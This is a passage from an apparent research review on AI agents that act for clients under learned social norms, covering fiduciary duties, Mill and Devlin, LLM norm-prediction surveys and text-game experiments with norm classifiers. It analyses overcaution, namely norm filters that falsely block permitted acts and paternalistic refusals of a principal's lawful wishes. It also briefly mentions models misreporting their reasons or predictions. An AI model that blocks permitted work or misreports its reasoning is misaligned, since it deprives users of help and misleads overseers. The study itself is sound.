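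Kolt describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to market it. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American agency law, an agent must use the principal's words, her conduct and the situation to infer "in a reasonable manner" what she wants. Sometimes it must ask. What most people want is useful evidence when nothing more specific is available, but the agent must still work out what this particular principal wants.

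The *Restatement* also requires agents to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts they know she would want. A human agent who had read the client's calendar would therefore have had to warn her about the five-year deposit. Without that warning, she would have had a good complaint, even if most people approved of fixed deposits.

Every question an agent asks takes some of the time its principal was trying to save. Kolt suggests training agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, so that they are more likely to ask for clarification. Someone would still have to decide how uncertain an agent must be before it interrupts.

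Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, applies fiduciary duties to the design of conversational AI. Erickson observes that current safeguards often follow impersonal rules about what is "appropriate" for a user to see, and argues that a fiduciary system could consider the individual user's health and well-being instead. Such a system could be accused of paternalism, since it might refuse to tell a user which vape to buy even though the decision is his.

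Erickson replies that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority. It could refuse illegal or highly unethical acts and otherwise give the information with a warning. An agent that spends money could similarly raise its concern and then follow the client's decision. Erickson admits the line is hard to draw and lists factors such as how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it falls on the user or on others. This is close to Mill's example of the bystander at the bridge, except that Mill would not have let "highly unethical" count against an act that harmed nobody.

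Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places fiduciary duties on the developer, who controls how the assistant behaves and can change it at any time. The duties arise when a company builds an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, and the user comes to rely on it over a long period. Loyalty requires the developer to use its control in users' interests. Care requires informed judgment, which includes looking for harms that individual users can't see. Good faith limits the purposes for which the developer may revise the system, and candor requires it to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves.

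Candor applies directly to norm filters, because Lange includes shifts in "intervention thresholds" among the changes a developer should disclose, so a company that made its filter stricter would have to tell its users. Loyalty may apply too. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she profits breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong is deciding under a conflict of interest. Lange's main example is a developer that trains an assistant to keep users engaged. By the same reasoning, a developer who sets a filter's threshold mainly to avoid embarrassing news stories also seems to have a conflict of interest, even if the threshold suits most users.

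Khan and Pozen objected to earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They argued that the conflict of interest is built into the companies' business, that the duties would be hard to enforce at scale, and that calling companies fiduciaries could displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the claim to assistants that people come to rely on, and by proposing internal measures to complement regulation, such as separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the features that affect users. Under Lange's proposal, a developer that can neither remove a conflict nor keep it from influencing decisions must stop the activity. A company whose revenue depends on engagement has little reason to adopt such a demanding rule voluntarily.

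Fiduciary duties protect people outside the relationship less. Lange's definition of loyalty forbids putting third parties' interests ahead of the user's, and the paper leaves conflicts between users for later work. In agency law, the main limit is that an agent need only follow lawful instructions. Kolt addresses risks to other people separately, under a principle of "inclusivity". A lawful sales practice that relies on customers not reading the small print could therefore satisfy a duty of loyalty to the business. To object to it, we need something like social alignment or the harm principle.

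### Norms for an agent that is not a person

The arguments so far about whose standard should apply mostly rest on the assumption that we can judge an agent's action as we would a person's. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) disputes this. He argues that training systems to learn ethics by imitating human behavior or judgments relies on the "mimetic fallacy" (Claire Benn's term), the assumption that the same norms apply to a language model agent as to a human in the same situation.

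Most norm models are trained on sentences that describe what people do, which is a problem because whether an act is acceptable can depend on who does it. Many people would accept a friend's help in writing a condolence note but object to a program that writes and sends it. The number of times an act is repeated can also matter, as in Korinek and Balwit's surveillance example. Lazar describes asking GPT-4 to imagine being an assistance robot that sees a woman leaving a supermarket with heavy bags and a small child. GPT-4 answered that it would rather carry the groceries than hold the child's hand, because holding hands is intimate and a robot doing it might make the child or the mother anxious. A model that had learned only what a kind neighbor would do might have chosen to hold the child's hand.

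A defender of human norms could reply that an agent's act is the principal's own. If Ana may buy a train ticket, she may have a program buy it for her. This argument holds when the effect is the same whoever acts, as it is for most purchases and bookings, so labels about human conduct are still useful for much of an agent's work. The argument is much less convincing for apologies, condolences and other acts that people value partly because of who performs them. For those, researchers have to ask people about agents directly, as some now do in experiments on norms for agents acting for others.

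Lazar's second complaint is about justification, and is narrower than some critics' objection that predicting moral judgments amounts to prescribing them. If a client asks why the filter blocked her order, the only honest answer is that the model is good at predicting what some representative people would think, which Lazar calls a poor justification. He would prefer a model that identifies the morally relevant features of the situation and bases its decision on them. It could also follow an instruction to pursue its goals only when the downsides are reasonable and to check back when unsure.

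A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Kolt notes that whether AI agents accurately report what they know is an open scientific question. Still, stated reasons are useful even if they are unreliable, because people can respond to them. If a filter reports that it blocked the fish heads "because they could be a health hazard in a public gallery", instead of giving only a score of 0.31, the artist can reply that they will be frozen and behind glass.

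Lazar also remarks that "intuitive disgust is a fallible moral guide" to new social practices. He is writing about AI companions, which some people find repellent. Devlin and Hart also disagreed about disgust, which Devlin counted among the forces behind the moral law. If Lazar is right, people's first reactions to AI agents are weak evidence of what agents should be allowed to do, and a norm model trained on those reactions would keep reproducing them after people had changed their minds.

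### One case under each standard

Ruth is 71, and her husband died two months ago. She tells her agent to give £150,000 of her £180,000 savings to a donkey sanctuary, and to write and tell her two grown children, who expected to inherit the money. She lives in England, where children have no general claim on a living parent's savings. Suppose 70 percent of people who heard this much would call the gift unacceptable.

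| Standard | Verdict on the gift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority acceptability | Block | Most people disapprove. |
| Direct alignment | Pass | Ruth wants it. |
| Social alignment | Probably pass | People broadly agree that owners may give their money away. |
| Mill's harm principle | Pass | She owes the children no definite duty that the gift would break. |
| Devlin's test | Probably pass | Disapproval by 70 percent falls short of what a random jury would unanimously condemn. |
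| Hart's view | Pass, unless grief has impaired her judgment | He allows some protection of people from themselves. |
| Role of a good assistant | Check with her, then pass | Her request may not reflect her settled values. |
| Fiduciary duty | Warn her, then pass | She may need the money for her own care. |

Only the majority standard blocks the gift because people disapprove of it. Even Devlin, who was the most willing to enforce shared morality, required much more than a majority. The other standards differ mainly in what the agent should do before sending the money. Direct alignment, taken literally, lets the agent send it at once if Ruth wants that. A good assistant or a fiduciary would first mention that £30,000 won't pay for many years in a care home, and might ask whether she would like to wait a few months. That is a small delay for a payment she may be unable to reverse, though an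 agent that did the same for every unusual purchase would be unbearable.

The letter to the children needs a separate decision. Under direct alignment, the agent would write and send it. Lazar's argument gives a reason to hesitate, since a rule that lets a friend or a solicitor write on Ruth's behalf may not extend to a program that writes as if it were her. The agent could draft the letter and leave Ruth to send it.

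Suppose Ruth also owes a builder £60,000, which she could no longer pay after the gift. Mill would count this as breaking a definite obligation, and under social alignment the builder's loss would count. A good assistant would refuse to help her leave him unpaid. A fiduciary would have to consider whether the gift was still lawful. Direct alignment alone would still allow the gift if Ruth doesn't mind about the builder. The majority's verdict now depends on how the agent describes the gift. If the agent writes "I donate part of my client's savings to an animal charity", most people would probably approve, and the filter would let it through.

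## Surveys of average social judgment and how well models predict it

The 70 percent disapproval rate in the example of Ruth's gift was assumed, but a working norm filter has to estimate that figure. Researchers test such estimates by asking many people to rate everyday conduct and comparing their answers with a model's predictions. These tests provide evidence about e, the rate at which a norm model misjudges the majority. Recent models predict ratings in the United States well, but predict differences between countries much less well.

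### Delphi and its critics

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021, as a paper and as a website where anyone could type in a situation and read a verdict. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) report in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that its developers trained T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, first on questions about common sense and then on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. The judgments came from five crowdsourced datasets. Four of these, Social Chemistry 101, Scruples, ETHICS and Moral Stories, pair descriptions of conduct with moral judgments, and the fifth consists of social media posts that annotators had checked for offensiveness. Delphi answered with a label (good, bad or discretionary) and a short phrase such as "It's ok."

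Visitors to the site soon posted examples of bad verdicts. In response, the developers added a notice that Delphi was strictly a research demonstration and updated it to stop racist and sexist answers. They also replied to the criticism in an article that listed open questions, such as what moral principles a system like this learns from training.

According to Fraser and colleagues, Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project, arguing that morality is too complex and open-ended for a model to learn and that nobody can hold a model accountable for its verdicts. They also argued that an average of moral judgments often reflects the status quo and "is not inherently correct".

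The underlying dispute is whether a model can describe moral opinion without prescribing it. Delphi's developers built it to describe what people think, but answers such as "It's not ok" didn't mention who thought so, and a reader could easily take them for rulings. A clearer notice solves most of this problem on a website, but not when somebody connects the model to an agent, as researchers later did in text games. The model's judgments then determine what the agent may do, even if the developers call them descriptions. Fraser and colleagues ask what a machine should do when 70 percent of annotators think an action is right and 30 percent think it is wrong. They point to a survey about self-driving cars in which most respondents thought it better for a car to hit overweight people than athletes, which may be an accurate description of opinion but would be a terrible rule for a car.

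Delphi also misjudged what most people think in some cases. Fraser and colleagues gave it 16 short scenes from an earlier psychology study in which someone breaks a social convention but no moral rule. In one, a man at lunch puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. When 330 people aged 18 to 40 rated the moral wrongness of such scenes from 0 to 4, the average was 0.2. Delphi labeled 11 of the 16 scenes "wrong", including the one with the salad, and none "discretionary".

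If Delphi had been used as a filter, those 11 verdicts would have been false blocks. They were errors in predicting what the majority thinks, since hardly anyone thinks the ketchup is immoral. One likely cause is that some of the training data, such as the rules of thumb in *Social Chemistry 101*, cover manners and taste as well as morals, so training did little to teach the model the difference between "odd" and "wrong".

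To the extent that Delphi reflected people's opinions, it reflected those of a particular group. Fraser and colleagues reworded standard morality questionnaires so that Delphi could answer them. Its answers gave more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, a pattern that psychologists associate with young, liberal, well-educated Westerners. The annotators were also fairly young and well educated, as far as their demographics were recorded. Fraser and colleagues suggest that merging everyone's answers into a single label removed the other views. An early version of Delphi answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew Research poll, 59 percent of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39 percent thought it should be illegal. The update moved Delphi toward the majority view, but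 each version gave everyone the same answer.

The questionnaires were designed for people, and Delphi was sensitive to their wording. For example, it disagreed that an action that follows society's traditions "can never be wrong", but also disagreed that such an action "may be wrong". Fraser and colleagues therefore averaged over several wordings of each item, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single answer.

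### Everyday manners in the United States

Current models are far larger than Delphi and learn about norms from general text as well as from labeled judgments. Strimling and colleagues ran the most direct test of them. In January 2023 they recruited 555 Americans online, balanced by gender, age, education and political ideology. Each participant rated 50 of 555 combinations of a behavior and a setting, such as reading in church. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of each combination five times and took the mean of its answers.

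The estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the average ratings. The model had an advantage because it could answer in decimals, while participants could use only whole numbers. When the researchers rounded the model's answers, it still came closer to the averages than 553 of the 555 participants. Three models released later in 2025 did nearly as well.

| Model | Average error on the 0–9 scale | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when rounded |
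|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 accounted for more of the variation than GPT-4.5 (91 percent), but its average error was larger. It was better at predicting how people rank behaviors and worse at predicting the ratings themselves. The ratings matter for a filter with a fixed threshold, though a designer who knew that a model's predictions were consistently too high or too low could adjust the threshold.

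An average error of 0.68 is small, but some individual errors were very large. The next table lists some of the scenarios that GPT-4.5 misjudged most, along with the other models' estimates.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.7 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Reading in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
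| Reading in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Writing at a job interview | 4.9 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Reading on a downtown sidewalk | 4.5 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Suppose a filter blocked everything with an estimate below 4.5, the middle of the scale, and we treated people's average rating as the majority's verdict. Six of the estimates in the table would make the filter block something people accept, such as reading in class. Three would make it allow reading on a sidewalk, which people rated just below the middle. The errors about kissing and mumbling are as large as some of these but wouldn't change the filter's decision. So a designer can't tell from the average error how often a filter would go wrong. That depends on how many actions people rate near the threshold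 and how many large errors a model makes elsewhere.

Strimling and colleagues offer some speculative explanations. People who rated reading in church were probably thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models' ratings may have reflected reading a novel. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but at the movies it is the considerate way to talk. In both cases, the short description left out a detail that people filled in from experience. A filter that judges each proposed action from a one-sentence description has the same problem.

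The models also tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. If four models had equally large, uncorrelated errors, averaging their estimates would halve the typical error. With correlations of 0.49, averaging would reduce it by only about a fifth. Having a second model check the first therefore protects against mistakes less than a designer might expect.

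### Whether the comparison was fair

The participants gave their own ratings instead of estimating the average, so someone who knows that most people disapprove of singing on a bus, but doesn't mind it herself, would lose points for an honest answer. Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, thinks the comparison favored the participants, because human answers define what counts as correct. That would be an advantage if they had been trying to guess what other people would answer, but they weren't asked to do that.

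Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they believe the shared norm is, and only partly their own preference. They accept that a better test would give people and models the same task. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), did this by having six models and 320 people estimate the average ratings for the same 555 scenarios. The models were clearly more accurate than the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, as if they were judging the behavior right or wrong rather than estimating a population's average.

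The people made different mistakes, so averaging their guesses made the result much more accurate. Averaging the models' estimates helped little because the models made very similar mistakes. Combining people and models worked best. A company wanting a better estimate of majority opinion would therefore probably gain more from adding some human guesses than from adding another model.

### Ninety societies

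The study by Strimling and colleagues covered only Americans. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested whether models can also predict how norms differ between countries. It used a survey reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviors in 10 situations on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating for each of the 150 scenarios.

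Within a single society, the models' estimates still matched people's ratings well, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 across the 150 scenarios. But a model could do well on this measure by giving the same estimates for every country, because some behavior is more acceptable than other behavior almost everywhere. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also took one scenario at a time and tested how well the models predicted which societies were stricter about it. The average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised it to between 0.26 and 0.40.

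The models also made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was, on average, 43 to 49 percent of the spread in the survey. The models were also often wrong about which societies were stricter, so they captured even less of how far each society differed from the average. If people in one society rated a behavior one point below the international average, the models' estimates for that society were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points below it.

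Suppose a filter approves any behavior that a model estimates people would rate above zero. If the international average for a behavior is +0.6 and the average in one country is −0.4, a model that recovers 0.3 of the difference would estimate +0.3 for that country. The filter would then approve something that people there, on average, find inappropriate. It could also block something that people accept in a country more permissive than average. Both errors are most likely in the countries that differ most from the international average.

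Accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviors that survey participants tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more about cultural differences over vulgarity than about ordinary habits, which would give the models more text to learn from. They regard this as provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviors.

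Errors were also smaller for more developed societies. These societies tended to have more typical norms and ratings that varied more between scenarios, and both features were associated with smaller errors. After Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for these features, most or all of the advantage disappeared, so there is only weak evidence that the models have learned more about rich countries.

The models' answers leaned more clearly Western when the question didn't name a society. Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. A designer who asks a model what "most people" would accept, without naming a population, will probably get the model's idea of American or similar norms.

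The models were also slightly too strict, rating the scenarios on average 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable than the participants did. The sample may explain some of this gap, since the average participant was 28 and about 70 percent were students, who may be more permissive than older people. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its predictions of which societies were stricter barely improved, so the high share of students probably doesn't explain its poor performance on cultural differences.

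#### Asking in the local language

People in each society had answered the survey in a local language, while the models had received English prompts. For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, Eriksson and colleagues prompted the models in the survey language instead. Average errors fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, and the correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The estimates for different societies also moved further apart, which restored 22 to 69 percent of the missing spread.

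Some of that extra spread seems to have come from the languages used. The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using each country's own language made the estimates differ more, but the additional differences matched the real ones better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a simpler check because both used the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the differences between those two countries, in English or in Arabic.

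Similarly, a study of broader moral values found that models underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations even in local languages, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Translating the prompt is easy and seems to help a little, so it is worth doing, but it doesn't make a model a reliable source on local norms.

#### Norms that change

Twenty-six of the societies had taken part in a similar survey between 2000 and 2003. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate people's ratings now and twenty years ago, and compared the estimated changes with the measured ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65 percent of the scenarios, and the other three models for 46 to 52 percent. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56 percent of them.

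The comparison is rough because the two surveys sampled different people, but it adds to Korinek and Balwit's worry that an operator might not notice when society's preferences change. A company can't assume its norm model will stay accurate after such changes, so it would need to survey people again from time to time.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can match people's verdicts and still weigh a situation differently. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues tested this with 500 cases from ETHICS in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026). Three annotators from a pool of five judged each case and, for most kinds of case, chose reasons from a fixed list. The best three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority label 88 to 89 percent of the time.

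For everyday moral cases, people and models that judged an action wrong could choose one or more of ten principles, such as harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. For example, if a person chose harm and respect and a model chose respect and promise-keeping, the overlap would be 0.33. The average overlap was 0.35 between people and models and 0.42 between one person and another.

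The second figure weakens the paper's case somewhat, because it shows that people often disagree with each other about reasons too. A new model agrees with a person only slightly less than another person would. The three best models agreed with each other much more, with an average overlap of 0.69, so someone who consulted several models would get a much narrower range of reasons than someone who asked several people. The study had only five annotators, though, so it is weak evidence about people's reasons in general, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

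A norm filter that matches people's judgments for different reasons can fail when the details change. Suppose an agent sends a curt message cancelling a client's dinner with a friend an hour beforehand, and both people and a model rate this unacceptable. If people's ratings depend on the broken promise and the model's rating depends on the curt wording, a politer message would change the model's rating but not people's. A test that contained only the original case would count the model as correct.

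### Disapproval and punishment

People often disapprove of something without thinking that anyone should act on it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied what people expect to happen after somebody breaks a norm. Each of 871 American participants rated three of 450 situations from *Social Chemistry 101*, such as a man wearing his friend's and brother's underwear. They said what family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would do, and what they should do. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, telling an authority and keeping away.

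Participants judged 78 percent of the situations socially inappropriate. Yet doing nothing made up 60 percent of the reactions they expected from strangers, 38 percent of those from acquaintances and 22 percent of those from close friends and family. Confrontation rose from 8 percent of the reactions expected from strangers to 35 percent of those expected from people close to the offender.

Six models answered the same questions and expected more punishment than the participants did, overestimating both gossip and confrontation. When asked what observers *should* do, the models shifted from gossip toward confrontation, while the participants still favored restraint. The models' predictions were least accurate for strangers, although several models did expect strangers to intervene less. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated how wrong the situations were about as people did, so a model can accurately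 judge how much people disapprove and still mispredict what they would do.

The participants' answers are only predictions. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how often others enforce norms. If the participants did so too, the models would be even further from real behavior. However, some situations had only three raters, and the researchers tested only one prompt wording, so another wording might have produced milder answers.

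This study comes closer than the others to measuring toleration, though a stranger who does nothing may just feel that it isn't her place to speak. Blocking an errand is a kind of intervention, so a designer might try to avoid false blocks by having a norm model predict whether people would want someone to step in, instead of whether they would disapprove. That prediction is better suited to a filter, but these results suggest that current models would overestimate how often people want someone to step in.

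### The participants as principals

Haggstrom warns against confusing knowledge of social norms with an inclination to follow them. Haggstrom quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which imperial China's civil service exams on Confucian ethics selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear. The warning matters most for an agent that checks its own actions. A norm filter depends less on the model's inclinations because a separate rule blocks actions, but the model still has to report its prediction honestly.

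Even an honest and accurate prediction is about the group, and none of the surveys measured how well a model's verdicts fit the person an agent works for. Testing that requires a case where the group's judgment and the person's wishes differ, and a record of what the person wants. *Whose Norms?*, by Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, tests models on conflicts of this kind. In one scenario, a guest at a home in Japan would prefer to keep his shoes on, but custom expects him to take them off, and the model has to choose between the two. The host also has a stake in the decision, so siding with the guest isn't automatically right.

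The American survey contains some of the data such a test would need. Strimling and colleagues used each participant's distance from the group average as a measure of accuracy. This distance was larger than GPT-4.5's error for all 555 participants. It can also be read as the distance between a participant's own standard and the majority's. A researcher could compare the model's estimates with each person's ratings to find out how many people the model fits badly and on which behaviors.

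The result would be hard to interpret. If participants mostly report the norm they perceive, as Strimling and colleagues argue, someone whose ratings are far from the average may have misjudged the norm rather than rejected it. The participants also rated behavior that people don't delegate to an agent, such as belching, whistling and holding hands. To learn whether a filter suits a principal, researchers would have to ask her what she wants done on her behalf.

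## Simulation experiments with agents steered by learned norms

The surveys tested norm models on their own. To find out how a norm model changes what an agent does, researchers have attached one to agents in small simulated worlds, mostly text games. In experiments from 2019 to 2022, the agents behaved somewhat better with a norm model, but sometimes did much worse at their task. The models were tiny by current standards, so the designs of these experiments now matter more than their scores. Experiments from 2026 instead test whether an agent can work out a group's rules from how its members behave and react.

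### The Goofus and Gallant classifier

Frazier and colleagues trained several classifiers on half of the sentences from the comic strip and tested them on the other half. The best was a version of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, which scored 91 percent. Without training on the comic, BERT scored 61 percent.

Few agents face situations like those in a children's comic, so the researchers also tested the classifiers on the plot handbook and the science fiction summaries. With no further training, the best accuracy was 74 percent on the handbook and 73 percent on the science fiction. After training on labeled examples from each source, the best accuracy rose to 84 and 87 percent. Al Nahian and colleagues later cited 83 and 85 percent as the accuracy without further training, but those figures are much closer to the results after that training.

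The precision and recall figures in the paper imply that about three-quarters of the handbook sentences had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have matched the classifier's 74 percent. The classifier had still learned something, since its answers correlated weakly with the true labels (0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the science fiction, always giving the more common label would have scored about 62 percent. BERT did best on the handbook but scored only 65 percent on the science fiction, where another model, XLNet, did best. A designer with no labels for a new setting couldn't have known which model to choose.

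In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) used the comic-trained classifier to retrain GPT-2, an early text generator, by penalizing it whenever it wrote a sentence that the classifier called non-normative. According to human readers, the share of non-normative sentences fell from 73 to 53 percent for handbook plots and from 27 to 18 percent for science fiction. The largest fall, from 58 to 23 percent, was for short stories about ordinary events such as jogging or taking a test. But the classifier had transferred poorly to those stories, so the researchers had collected new labels and trained another one. The poor transfer matters because an agent that runs errands works in settings much more like these stories than like science fiction.

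In 2025, some of the same researchers released the comic as a public dataset. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) report 94 percent accuracy for a newly trained BERT classifier. A model that only detects positive or negative feeling scored 62 percent, so the classifier did more than pick out unpleasant words. The classifier struggled with mixed conduct, such as when a boy admits to breaking his father's camera and apologizes. Breaking the camera is bad and admitting it is good, but the dataset allows only one label per sentence.

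### Three ways to combine task and norms

Al Nahian and colleagues attached the 2019 classifier to reinforcement learning agents, which try actions, receive numerical rewards, and gradually come to favor the actions that lead to more reward. The game gave rewards only for progress on the task. In the formulas below, L_norm and L_non are the classifier's normative and non-normative scores for the sentence describing an action. Each score could be any positive or negative number, and a higher score meant more confidence.

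Two of the agents, GG-pos and GG-mix, learned from an altered reward:

GG-pos: R = R_env × L_norm

GG-mix: R = R_env × (L_norm − L_non)

R_env is the reward the game gave for the action, and R is the reward the agent learned from. Suppose stamping a form earns 10 points and the classifier scores it 1.5 for normative and 0.5 for non-normative. GG-pos learns from a reward of 15 and GG-mix from a reward of 10. If the classifier reverses the two scores, GG-pos gets a reward of 5, but GG-mix gets −10 and learns to avoid stamping.

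The third agent, GG-shaped, learned from the game's own reward, and the classifier re-ranked its options just before it chose:

GG-shaped: L′(a) = L(a) × (L_norm − L_non)

L(a) is the agent's preference score for action *a*, and L′(a) is the adjusted score, which determines how likely the agent is to take the action. This method is called policy shaping because it changes the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of its reward.

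Multiplying the reward has the drawback that when an action earns nothing in the game, R_env is zero and so is the altered reward, however kind the action is. GG-pos and GG-mix therefore can't directly reward a good deed that isn't part of the task, while GG-shaped can make any action more or less likely.

The re-ranking formula can reverse the effect its designers wanted when preference scores are negative. If an agent gives a kind action and an unkind action a score of −1 each, and the classifier's difference is 2 for the kind one and −2 for the unkind one, the kind action drops to −2 and the unkind one rises to 2. Unless the code kept preference scores positive, this would have weakened the method.

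### The locker room, the bank robbery and the post office

The researchers built three worlds, in each of which the task conflicted with good behavior in a different way. They trained every agent five times in each world, along with a baseline agent that ignored the classifier.

In the first world, the agent belongs to a sports team and must collect its gear, attend a team meeting and go out to play. The task requires no social behavior, but the agent can also help, interrupt or annoy its teammates. Every agent reached the maximum task score. The researchers counted about 40 percent of the actions that GG-pos and GG-shaped took as normative, while the baseline learned that it didn't need such actions. But the paper's definition of a normative action, taken literally, covers anything that neither advances the task nor makes it fail. That would include annoying teammates, so some of the 40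 percent may have been bad behavior.

In the superhero world, the agent has to find out about a bank robbery and stop it. It can beat an informant and shoot the robbers, or take a longer route in which it does the informant a favor and talks the robbers into surrendering. The baseline tended to take the short, violent route. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one, and again every agent earned the maximum score. GG-shaped took the peaceful route more often than not, but less consistently. At each step, the program randomly picked one of three crowd-written sentences for each action, so if the classifier mislabeled one of them, the same action could move up the ranking on one turn and down on another.

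In the post office, the agent earns points for finding and stamping forms. It can also help customers and a coworker, but each time it does, it loses the chance to earn points for one form. GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone, as expected, since their formulas multiply the task reward, which is zero for helping. GG-shaped helped far more often and earned about 40 percent of the best task score observed.

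### What the classifier took for good behavior

The paper lists the classifier's average scores for 36 actions, rescaled as probabilities. These are some of them:

| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Persuade robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
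| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

Only five of the 36 actions scored as more non-normative than normative: beating the informant and walking east, west, north and south. A filter that blocked those five would have kept the agent from walking in any compass direction while letting it annoy its teammates and shoot the robbers. Blocking walking, which nobody objects to, is a false block, and allowing the other two actions is a false pass. Both errors come from misjudging what people think.

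The crowd workers may have caused some of these errors by sometimes adding charged words to dull actions such as going or waiting. Even so, the scores make the superhero result harder to explain, because shooting the robbers scored slightly better on average than persuading them to surrender, yet the agents that learned from the classifier mostly chose persuasion. The averages may hide differences between the three wordings, but the agents' good behavior is weak evidence that the classifier understood the situation.

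### Delphi in the adventure games

Hendrycks and colleagues tested their filter in the 25 Jiminy Cricket games, which are far larger than these three worlds. The games have more than 2,000 locations and nearly 5,000 objects, and most were written as commercial puzzles. The researchers labeled thousands of possible actions by whether they were good or bad, whether they affected the player or others, and how serious they were.

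In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) wanted to use Delphi in these games, but it was too big to run at every step. They also couldn't score every possible command, because a player could type around 10¹⁴ commands at each step in a game of average difficulty. Their agent, GALAD, therefore uses Delphi only in advance, to train a smaller model that suggests actions.

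The researchers collected transcripts of people and programs playing other text games. They then trained a version of GPT-2 about a hundredth of Delphi's size to predict the next action from the two latest messages on the screen. Training of this kind lowers a number called the loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the action that the player actually took:

L_seq = −log P(a | c)

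Here *a* is the recorded action, *c* is the text on the screen, and P(a | c) is the probability that the model gave that action. GALAD multiplies this loss by a weight that depends on Delphi's opinion:

L_AD = λ × (1 − P(bad | c, a)) × L_seq

P(bad | c, a) is the probability Delphi gives to action a being bad in situation c, and λ is a constant that sets the overall scale. If Delphi gives stealing a lamp a 90 percent chance of being bad and opening a door a 10 percent chance, the door counts nine times as much in training. The small model therefore learns to suggest opening doors and seldom suggests theft.

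When GALAD plays, the small model proposes a few actions and the agent chooses among them only to increase its game score. Delphi has influenced which actions the model proposes, but it never checks an action that the agent is about to take. This design avoids a constant conflict between the score and the norms, but nothing stops the agent from taking a bad action if the model proposes one. The design would also be awkward for an agent with many clients, because changing the standard means retraining the model that proposes the actions.

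### The 25 percent and the 4 percent

Ammanabrolu and colleagues started each agent at five places in each of the 25 games and repeated every experiment five times. These are the averages:

| Agent | Harm score | Share of game completed | Harm per unit of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm model | 2.35 | 3.48% | 0.68 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' filter | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
| Same filter, more data for suggesting actions | 2.16 | 3.62% | 0.60 |
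| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |
| GALAD trained to favor bad actions | 2.20 | 3.49% | 0.63 |
| GALAD plus a filter using the games' own labels | 0.45 | 3.52% | 0.13 |

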